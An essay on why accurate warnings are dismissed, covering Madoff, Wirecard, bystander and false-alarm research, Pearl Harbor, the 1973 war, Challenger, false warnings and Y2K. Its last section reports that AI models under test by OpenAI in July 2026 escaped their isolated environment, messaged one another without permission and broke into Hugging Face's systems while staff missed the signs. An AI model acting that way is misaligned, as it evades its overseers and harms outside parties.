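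The unfinished examinations made things worse, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud. The investors had no way of knowing how little the SEC had checked. An examination for front-running would have ended in much the same way whether or not his shares existed, so it provided almost no evidence that they did.

### Wirecard and the German regulator

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, did worse than dismiss a warning about Wirecard, a payments company near Munich that was then part of Germany's main share index. In January 2019, the Financial Times reported that an executive in Wirecard's Singapore office was suspected of using forged contracts. The newspaper's reporter Dan McCrum had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and a whistleblower had now supplied internal documents. Wirecard denied the allegations, and its share price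 fell sharply.

In February BaFin banned new short selling of Wirecard shares for two months. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers, whom it suspected of manipulating the market. These steps probably reassured investors, just as the SEC's examinations had reassured Madoff's.

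BaFin had some reason to distrust short sellers, who can profit from false bad news as well as true. Prosecutors in Munich had also told it that traders were planning another attack on Wirecard. But short sellers lose money if the price rises, so a short position is evidence that the seller expects the price to fall. It is weaker evidence that the accusation is true, because a rumour may be enough to lower the price for a while. BaFin could have investigated the short sellers and also found out whether Wirecard's money existed. It did ask a small accounting watchdog to review the company's books, but the watchdog had not finished when Wirecard collapsed 16 months later.

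Asking the banks was the decisive check. Wirecard claimed that trustees were holding €1.9 billion for it, about a quarter of its balance sheet. The Financial Times later reported that for three years the company's auditor, EY, had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of confirming the balances directly with a bank in Singapore. By 2020 the money was supposedly in the Philippines, but in June two banks there said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents showing its deposits were false. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists that September.

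### Tips and rewards since Madoff

The inspector general's consultants made 37 recommendations to the SEC's examinations office, which agreed to all of them. They wanted the office to record every tip, assess it within 30 days and start any examination within 60 days. They also wanted examiners to verify a sample of trades with an independent third party whenever someone made a specific allegation of fraud. This check may be the most useful recommendation, because examiners can do it without first deciding whether a famous broker could be a criminal. In 2011 the SEC began using a central database for tips from the public and referrals from other agencies.

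Congress also created a paid whistleblower programme in 2010. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that a whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The programme covers Ponzi schemes as well as insider trading and accepts whistleblowers' own analysis, so work like Markopolos's could now earn a reward.

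The SEC's annual payments to whistleblowers vary widely. It awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024) and over $60 million to 48 people in 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards totaling more than $158 million in the year to September 2026. Smoak's law firm, which represents whistleblowers, considers the SEC less generous than it used to be, despite the increase from 2025.

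These totals are poor evidence of whether the programme works, because they depend heavily on a few large cases that may have begun years earlier. Research on deterrence is more informative. In a 2022 study, the accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies already exposed to similar rewards under state laws. Accounting fraud fell more at the newly exposed companies. This suggests that rewards discourage some fraud, but it does not show whether SEC staff have become better at recognizing accurate tips that sound strange.

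Rewards could even make that harder. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, but the other 15,000 still amount to roughly 60 every working day. The SEC (2026) reported only 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. Every tipster who hopes for an award also has the financial motive that Lamore distrusted in Markopolos, so staff who distrust that motive would now have grounds to dismiss most tips.

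The SEC's 2025 report gives the number of tips but not how many staff investigated or how many rejected tips later proved accurate. The agency could estimate how many accurate tips it rejected by sampling frauds that have come to light and searching its database for earlier tips about them, as Kotz did by hand for Madoff.

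## What makes people and organisations turn accurate warnings away?

Allied officials, Viennese professors and SEC examiners turned accurate warnings away for some of the same reasons. Psychologists have tested several of these mechanisms in experiments. The evidence about large organisations comes mostly from historians and sociologists who reconstructed disasters. Their accounts are detailed, but they leave out the many occasions when the same habits did no harm.

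### Calm bystanders

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied how people respond to a sign of danger when those around them ignore it. Male students at Columbia University came for what they thought was an interview about city life. While they filled in a questionnaire, smoke came into the waiting room through a vent. The experimenters waited up to six minutes for the students to report it.

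| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student with two actors, who shrugged and went on writing | 1 of 10 students (10%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups.

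The students who stayed said afterwards they had decided there was no fire. They guessed that the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was truth gas. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a guide to the research, gives two standard explanations for this kind of inaction. People may assume that someone else will act (diffusion of responsibility), or other people's passivity may hold them back (social inhibition). The guesses about steam fit social inhibition better. Three calm people seem to have judged independently that there is no danger, but each may be calm only because the other two are.

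The groups were small, but later experiments support the general finding. Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results covering more than 7,700 people and found that people helped moderately less when bystanders were present, though the reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies. The effect seems weaker when the danger is obvious. Philpot and colleagues (2020) found that at least one bystander stepped in during about nine in ten of the 219 public arguments and assaults they watched on security-camera footage. A strange warning is usually more like the smoke than a street fight, because people have to decide whether anything is wrong.

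### False alarms

Forecasters worry that people will stop responding to tornado warnings, since about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used casualty records from 1986 to 2004 to compare US areas with different shares of false alarms, controlling for other differences. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

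This is a large effect, but casualty records do not show whether people heard a warning or why they ignored it. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people within about a month of a tornado or warning in their county. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. A false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with an estimated reduction of about 18% in the odds of taking any protective action.

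The respondents did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, and these ratings did not predict what respondents did. The survey covered only 17 places and had a response rate of 11%, so some other difference between the places could have produced the result.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect among 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether the person took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a study of 419 people in Japan during a tropical storm in 2023, found no significant effect of perceived false alarms.

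Experiments can test the effect of false alarms without comparing different places. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which participants decided whether to salt roads against ice. They followed advice less often when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes a game in which 2,000 people in Britain could lose all 500 of their points in an extreme season. After nine seasons, players whose forecasts had been accurate offered an average of 330 points for protection when warned, while players who had seen many false alarms offered 305. The difference was real but small, and the second group still offered far more with a warning than the 170 points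 they offered without one.

Together, these studies suggest that false alarms reduce people's trust in later warnings but usually do not destroy it. The main effect may be that people respond more slowly. A resident of Carnation, a Washington State town where a siren had repeatedly sounded by mistake, told Nautilus that at the next alarm she would wait to find out whether it was real.

Some loss of trust is reasonable, but people make a mistake when they extend that distrust to a different source or kind of evidence, as some British officials did with reports of the Holocaust.

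### Costly or shameful truths

A warning can be unwelcome because accepting it means paying for a remedy or admitting to having done harm. Psychologists call it "motivated reasoning" when people judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, which they can do without lying. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich says people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one, which is a much harder test.

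In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a test strip for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. The researchers had told some students that this meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. About half of those with the bad result repeated the test or otherwise checked it, compared with fewer than a fifth of those with the good result.

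This looks like wishful thinking, but the students' prior expectations could also explain it. Most students are healthy, so an unwelcome diagnosis was also an unlikely one. Much of the research has the same problem, because people's wishes often match what they already believed on other grounds.

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay largely avoided this problem in *Solution Aversion* (2014) by changing only the remedy. They showed US Republicans a scientific forecast of rising temperatures, along with a proposed remedy for climate change. Of those shown a free-market remedy, 55% accepted the forecast, compared with 22% of those shown one based on government regulation. Disliking a remedy is no reason to doubt the forecast, so this is better evidence of motivated disbelief, although the sample was small and the topic is unusually partisan.

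The finding may help explain why György Klein's middle-aged listeners in Budapest, who had more to lose, resisted the Auschwitz report more than young people did. It also suggests that people may judge the same evidence more fairly if the warning comes with a remedy they can accept.

### Prejudice against the speaker

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) she takes an example from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

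A listener who distrusts an honest person because of misleading evidence has made an innocent error, which Fricker does not count as testimonial injustice. She also describes how prejudice can stop a warning before anyone hears it, because nobody thinks to ask members of a distrusted group what they know.

Fricker's work defines the problem but does not measure how common it is. Experiments have given mixed results. Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar (2010) found that Americans rated trivia statements as slightly less likely to be true when someone with a foreign accent read them out, even though the listeners knew the speaker had not written them. Souza and Markman (2013) tested for the same effect and did not find it. CIDOB (2025), a research centre in Barcelona, asked 152 students to judge social media posts and found that the quality of the content mattered most.

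These studies used low-stakes claims, so they may be weak evidence of how officials treat alarming ones. Historical records can be better evidence when officials put their prejudice in writing, as some in the Foreign Office did when they wrote about Jewish witnesses.

Fricker proposes that listeners notice their own prejudice and raise their estimate of the speaker's credibility to compensate. This is sound in principle, but it is hard to tell how large the correction should be. Listeners can avoid that problem by running a decisive check where one exists. The opposite error, giving someone too much credibility, can also lead people to dismiss a warning, as Madoff's standing did.

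### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Organisations can miss a warning even when no single person has rejected it. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter made this argument about Japan's attack on the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. She called evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading material around it "noise". American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, but the few that now look significant arrived among many that pointed elsewhere.

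In autumn 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu where the American ships lay in Pearl Harbor, but it also wanted information about ships in other ports. On 27 November, Washington sent its commanders a "war warning" that listed possible targets in South-East Asia. The army commander in Hawaii guarded against sabotage by having his aircraft parked close together so that fewer guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb.

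About an hour before the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, an American destroyer reported that it had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance. There had been false submarine reports before, and the fleet's commander waited for confirmation. Soon afterwards, two radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took their call assumed the aircraft were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry.

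Wohlstetter stressed that the signals look clear only to someone who knows what happened next. The historian David Kahn argued in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991) that the real problem was too little information, because no intercepted message mentioned a coming attack on Pearl Harbor. Kahn's argument is stronger for the months before the attack, but Wohlstetter's better fits the final hour, when the submarine and the aircraft were direct evidence and each could be explained innocently.

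### A fixed assumption in Israel

Israel had plenty of relevant information before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. But its military intelligence service relied on a theory, which Israelis later called "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could threaten Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The theory had been based on good sources, but by late 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided to fight without those weapons.

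The Concept made it easy to explain each sign of war separately. Analysts attributed Egypt's troop movements to an exercise and Syria's to fear of an Israeli attack. A junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass the reports up. Then the Soviet Union suddenly evacuated its advisers' families from both countries. The evacuation should have counted heavily against the Concept, because an exercise would not explain it. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, still considered war unlikely the day before it began.

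A false alarm also played a part. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) reports that Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, had thought an attack likely in May 1973, when the intelligence officers did not. No attack came, and Elazar later complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them. Betts heard this secondhand from another scholar, but it suggests that the officers' correct judgment in May made their error in October harder to challenge.

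Giving raw reports more weight than settled analysis can also cause mistakes. A US Senate committee that Betts cites blamed a failure during the Cyprus crisis of 1974 on decision-makers who concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected considered analysis. Experts need some theory to make sense of thousands of reports, but they could better protect themselves against dismissing accurate warnings by writing down in advance which observations would count against their theory.

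In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira delayed switching on secret listening devices that might have revealed Egypt's plans, and let his superiors believe they were already on. If he is right, Israel's leaders, like Madoff's investors, took the lack of warnings from a check that nobody had made as evidence of safety.

### How Challenger's engineers came to bear the burden of proof

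The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings since 1981.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they had broken them to keep to a schedule. The design called for no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, studied it, decided that the seal still had a margin of safety and approved the next flight. They then judged later damage against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

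Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticised the reasoning behind this margin. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. Tests showed that a ring failed only when cut three times as deep, so NASA claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, and that the erosion was a clue that something was wrong.

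The night before the launch, the forecast was for temperatures below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings would be at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged them on a conference call. A contractor normally had to show that its equipment was safe to fly. But Thiokol had approved earlier flights despite the damage, so its engineers now had to show why this flight was different. The engineer Roger Boisjoly told the commission that they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. They could not, and Thiokol's managers overruled them during a break in the call.

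The engineers' evidence looked weak because it covered mainly flights with O-ring damage, and one of those was in warm weather. The commission later included the flights without it and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

The design expert Edward Tufte argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that a graph of all the flights would have persuaded the managers. Boisjoly and colleagues replied in 2002 that the engineers did not have all the temperatures such a graph needed. Either way, the managers did not need proof to delay the launch. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used data from earlier flights to estimate at least a 13% chance of catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F. A far lower probability would have justified waiting for warmer weather.

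Vaughan based her explanation on one accident, which she studied in unusual depth. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found the same pattern. Foam had struck shuttles so often that NASA treated the strikes as a maintenance problem, and engineers who wanted images of the damage had to prove there was a danger. However, Vaughan worked for the board, so its conclusion is only partly independent of hers.

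### What made warnings persuasive

A warning can fail because of how it is written, not only because of how it is received. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) studied how three governments and three international organizations received warnings about conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine in *Warning about War*. They argue in the concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, that earlier researchers had counted too many documents as warnings. Most reports on these countries either were not presented as warnings or hedged the warning so heavily that a reader could miss it.

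*Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) lists five traits of the most effective warners. They had already earned decision-makers' personal trust, had a good professional record, understood what the decision-makers cared about, shared their broad political outlook and were willing to take professional risks. Mukesh Kapila, a senior UN official, took such a risk in 2004 by speaking about Darfur on BBC radio, which gave people reason to think his warning was sincere.

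Meyer also advises warners to say how likely the danger is, when it might arrive and what decision-makers can do about it immediately. Comparisons with a familiar case can help, as when the recent war in Kosovo made it easier to win support for preventive action in Macedonia in 2001. But the wrong comparison can mislead. Meyer suggests European officials underestimated Covid-19 partly because they had planned for influenza.

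This research rests on case studies, so it cannot measure how much each trait helps. Only a warner's track record is directly relevant to accuracy. Personal trust and a shared outlook would help an inaccurate warner just as much, and a government that relies on these traits will tend to miss warnings from outsiders such as Markopolos. Meyer's advice helps warners who already have good evidence, but it does little to help listeners decide whom to believe.

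### Failures that nobody can prevent

Betts argues that better organization cannot prevent all intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and every remedy creates new problems. If analysts always assume the worst, they produce constant alarms that leaders learn to ignore. If someone is appointed devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, people soon stop taking them seriously. A leader who hears several competing experts may be unable to tell which is right. Officials are also short of time. During a brief period on the staff of the US National Security Council, Betts never managed to read all the intelligence relevant to the job.

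A habitual sceptic will also usually be right. Betts repeats a story about a British official who dismissed predictions of war from 1903 to 1950 and said, "I denied it each time. I was only wrong twice." The two exceptions were the world wars. A successful warning can make the sceptic's record look even better, because an enemy who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack, which would make the warning seem false.

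Betts mostly blames leaders who dismiss correct estimates. A CIA review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, quotes his view that failures happen more often "at the consuming than the producing end". Meyer and his co-authors put more weight on the quality of the warnings. The two views are compatible, since a leader can dismiss clear warnings and also receive many unclear ones.

Betts's pessimism is most convincing about an enemy's intentions. Sadat could have cancelled his attack at the last minute, so no check in September 1973 could have settled whether it would happen. Betts's pessimism applies much less to facts that someone can look up, such as whether a broker holds the shares he claims or how earlier O-rings performed in the cold.

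The table shows at which of the five stages each mechanism mainly causes a warning to fail. Some mechanisms act at more than one stage. For example, Siman-Tov's warning never arrived at the top because his superior did not accept it.

| Mechanism | Main stage | How it stops the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Signals lost in noise | 1. Arrival | The report stays among many others and does not reach someone who can act on it |
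| Hedged or buried wording | 2. Understanding | The reader does not realize that the report is a warning |
| Gradual acceptance of anomalies | 2. Understanding | Staff come to see signs of danger as normal |
| Calm bystanders | 3. Belief | People take one another's calm as evidence of safety |
| Earlier false alarms | 3. Belief | People trust the source less, or wait for confirmation |
| Prejudice against the speaker | 3. Belief | The listener gives a reliable source too little credibility |
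| A fixed assumption | 3. Belief | Analysts explain away each piece of evidence separately |
| Motivated disbelief | 3. Belief, or 4. Belief only in the abstract | The listener demands more proof of an unwelcome claim, or accepts it without facing what it implies |
| Diffusion of responsibility | 5. Action | Everyone assumes that someone else will respond |
| Reversed burden of proof | 5. Action | Managers refuse to take precautions until someone proves the danger |

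## How often are implausible warnings false?

The reports of the Holocaust, Semmelweis's findings and the tips about Madoff are famous because they were right. Few people write histories of warnings that officials correctly dismissed. A fair sample would include those too, and would probably make the people who dismissed the famous warnings look more reasonable.

In the earlier example of a reliable witness to a very rare event, only about one report in 112 was true. A historian who studied only disasters would find the true report and the official who rejected it, but not the 111 false reports that officials rejected for the same reasons.

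The famous cases can still show how accurate warnings fail, but not how often strange warnings are accurate or how to recognize the accurate ones. Experts dismissed Semmelweis and Markopolos, but they also dismiss people who claim to have built perpetual-motion machines. Dismissal is evidence for a warning only if experts dismiss a larger share of accurate warnings than of false ones, which seems unlikely.

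### Two false warnings that people believed

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl named Nayirah told the US Congressional Human Rights Caucus that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators at al-Addan hospital and leave them "on the cold floor to die". President George Bush repeated the story in the months before the war, and several senators cited it when they voted to authorize force in January 1991. The vote was 52 to 47, so three senators could have changed the result by switching sides, though those who cited the story may have had enough other reasons to vote for force.

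Middle East Watch's *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992) describes how human rights investigators visited the hospitals in March 1991, after Iraq's defeat, to check the story. Al-Addan had as many incubators as before the invasion, and doctors there said nothing of the kind had happened. Cemetery records showed that workers had buried 30 infants on one day in August 1990, but 19 of them had died before the invasion and their bodies had been kept in hospital morgues.

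Several independent witnesses had seemed to support the story. A man who called himself a surgeon told the UN Security Council that 120 newborn babies had been buried under his supervision, and Amnesty International reported 312 deaths. But the main witnesses had links to the Kuwaiti government. The public did not know that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. The supposed surgeon was an orthodontist, and he later admitted that he did not know how the babies had died. Kuwaiti health workers also told Middle East Watch that groups tied to their government had asked them to keep quiet unless they would endorse the story.

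Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm working for a group that the Kuwaiti government funded, organized the Kuwaiti side of both hearings. According to MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992), the firm apparently chose the incubator story after testing several horror stories on focus groups. Hill & Knowlton denied any wrongdoing. If the account is right, Americans would have heard this story whether or not it was true, because it upset people the most. The story resembles Price's example of lottery ticket number 1, where people doubt the report because it makes a good story.

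Iraq kept investigators out of Kuwait, so nobody could check the story decisively before the war, but a rough check was possible. Just as the war began, an article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) pointed out that one of Kuwait City's main hospitals had 13 incubators, which made 312 deaths hard to believe. All of Kuwait had about 200. Amnesty later withdrew its support for the story. *Human Rights and Wrongs*, in the London Review of Books, describes the story as important in strengthening support for the war.

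The second false warning came from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told intelligence officers, who code-named him "Curveball", that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks and that he had worked on the project. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented this account to the Security Council as part of the case for invading Iraq. The laboratories did not exist. In 2011 al-Janabi told *The Guardian* that he had invented them to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

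Curveball supplied technical detail and described a site where he really had worked. His story matched what analysts expected, because Iraq had run a secret biological weapons programme before 1991. Powell cited other sources too, one of whom US military intelligence had already identified as a fabricator. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the American assessment of the mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on Curveball.

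The Germans did not let American intelligence officers question Curveball. In 2002 a German official warned the CIA that Curveball might be making things up, but the agency kept relying on him. So the United States accepted a false warning partly because it disregarded an accurate one. Three days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors visited Curveball's former workplace and found a wall where he had said the trucks drove in. The invasion went ahead the next month.

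Neither story sounded absurd to its audience. Iraqi forces had killed hundreds of Kuwaiti civilians, and Iraq had hidden weapons before. The two cases are therefore little help in estimating how often absurd warnings are false. But they show that vivid detail and a government's endorsement can be very weak evidence, and that people may not check a claim carefully if it fits what they already think of an enemy.

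### Counting the false alarms

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of implausible warnings that are false. The most useful sample may be Edward Lawless's 1977 list of 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. Decades later, the sociologist Allan Mazur checked which of the warnings had proved right. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he judged 18 valid and 13 (about 42%) mistaken.

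Lawless chose his cases before scientists had settled many of them, which makes his sample much fairer than a list of famous disasters. But it includes only warnings that attracted public attention, and warnings that attracted none could be false much more often.

Mazur also found that the amount of hype around a warning was unrelated to whether it was true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more often than those from a government agent or an advocacy group. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT was an exception, because she wrote as a journalist, not a research scientist.

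Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. Their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, appeared in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and websites and interviewed experts, but most of the cases came from four books and papers, including Mazur's.

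Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against the risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, and in roughly another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. They excluded 11 more because no government had taken such action. Others involved a different risk from the one critics had dismissed, or a remedy that would have created a new danger.

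The four false alarms found among the 88 cases do not show how often warnings in general are false, because the sample contained only alleged false alarms and the definition leaves out many errors that matter to someone deciding what to believe. For example, one of the 11 unregulated cases was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but the claim led some British parents to refuse the vaccine.

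In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected that the 2007 study on which the chapter is based labelled uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds, such as a disputed statistical association or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption. Criteria like these could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but still conclude that false alarms are rare compared with neglected warnings. Their evidence can't support that comparison, because the two groups don't come from a common list of warnings. It does show that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm before the evidence justifies it.

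One of the four accepted cases was the American swine flu programme of 1976. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, and one of them died. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, officials suspended the programme because of a possible link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease.

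The decision may still have been reasonable. The programme's budget was $135 million, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth paying for if the probability of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. The true threshold was higher, because no vaccine prevents every case and this one probably had side effects. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This would have made a false alarm less harmful, but other officials thought distributing the vaccine would then take too long.

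### The year-2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and other services might fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion on repairs (*If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, The Conversation), and very little went wrong.

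The New Year would have been calm whether the repairs had worked or had been unnecessary. The best way to tell which was true is to look at places that made few repairs, much as the doctors' clinic in Vienna could be compared with the midwives' clinic. In September 1999, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy (Los Angeles Times, *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*). The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, describes the low level of disruption abroad as "somewhat surprising".

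The Australian economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), calls most Y2K spending unproductive or at least misdirected. He later pointed out in a blog post, *An echo of Y2K* (John Q, 2009), that many organizations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before they had finished their repairs. If the danger had been as great as people feared, some of their systems should have failed then.

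Defenders of the repairs reply that software companies sent corrected programs worldwide, so countries that did little still benefited from other people's work. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, also said more failures happened abroad than the press reported, because people were embarrassed to admit them (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

Both replies weaken the comparison between countries, but neither fully explains why the committee's forecasts were so wrong. Quiggin's argument about financial years also applies mainly to accounting software, not to the clocks inside industrial equipment. Most likely, the fault was real and some repairs were essential, but many others could have waited. Quiggin notes in *Y2K* that even an American report that called the programme a success concluded that small businesses had been right to wait and fix things when they failed.

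He also says that almost nobody published serious peer-reviewed research on the problem, and that 25 years later hardly anyone has changed their mind. Engineers could have settled much of the dispute at the time by setting the clocks forward on unrepaired test machines and publishing what broke. Without such a record, critics can treat any averted danger as a false alarm. The same problem arises when critics accuse AI researchers of crying wolf.

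### Hindsight bias

Knowing how a story ended makes the ending seem more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in experiments published in 1975. In one, volunteers read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some were not told the result. Others were told that the British had won, that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in one of two kinds of stalemate. All of them then estimated how likely each result had been, given the facts in the passage.

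The volunteers who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about a third, while those who believed the British had won put it at more than half. Volunteers who believed the Gurkhas had won also rated that result as much more likely than the uninformed group did. People judged facts in the passage to be more relevant when they fitted the reported result. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but they still could not ignore it.

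People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances that various events would happen during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates for events they thought had happened, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given.

This bias makes it hard to judge officials who dismissed an accurate warning. A reader who knows about Auschwitz will probably find the Riegner telegram more convincing than a careful official could have in August 1942. The bias also affects false warnings, since the doubts about the incubators look more obvious now than they did in 1990. Trying to forget the outcome doesn't seem to help much. It is better to look at what people wrote at the time, such as Harrison's note that the telegram resembled a war rumour, and at what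 other reports they were receiving.

### Can anyone pick out the good warnings in advance?

Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who had both worked for the US National Security Council, tried to answer this question in *Warnings* (2017). They call an accurate but ignored expert a "Cassandra", after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. Their "Cassandra coefficient" is a set of 24 factors covering the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. In a review of the book, Garber (2017) explains that the coefficient is a guide for an analyst's judgement, not a formula.

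Clarke and Eddy derived the factors from their own case studies. Their book *Warnings* (2017) describes seven of these, all accurate predictions of disaster. Without a comparable set of false warnings, they could not tell whether a factor was more common among true warnings.

Many of the factors also explain why people ignore a warning rather than whether it is true. For example, officials can be too busy, or the expert can have an off-putting personality, just as easily when the expert is wrong. Other factors, such as whether the person giving the warning is a proven expert who relies on data, seem more likely to help distinguish true warnings from false ones.

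Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a professional investor, applied the factors to several warnings. The reviewer concluded that they would have given the tips about Madoff, one of the book's own examples, "somewhat low priority". The person giving the warning scored high, but the warning itself and the critics scored low. Most of the other warnings came out as a firm "maybe". These are one reader's scores, and the reviewer expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of them. But if two careful people can get such different answers from the same factors, a busy official can't rely on the factors much.

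Nobody seems to have tested the factors on warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Mazur came closer with his own signs of a true warning, because he took the warnings from someone else's list. But he found those signs by studying the same 31 cases, and some patterns will appear by chance in a group that small. A proper test would need a second list of warnings, scored by people who did not know the outcomes.

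Clarke and Eddy also proposed a White House office to look for neglected warnings. Bayesian Investor thought it cheap enough to be worth trying, but doubted it would make much difference. If the office recorded every warning on arrival, including those it rejected, along with how likely each seemed, it could at least find out after some years how often the implausible ones were false.

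## Why did OpenAI miss the signs before the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment, communicated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to do any of this. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. On 27 June they traced an alert to agents that were passing messages to one another, but they let the test continue. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July, a week after the attack, that its own models were responsible.

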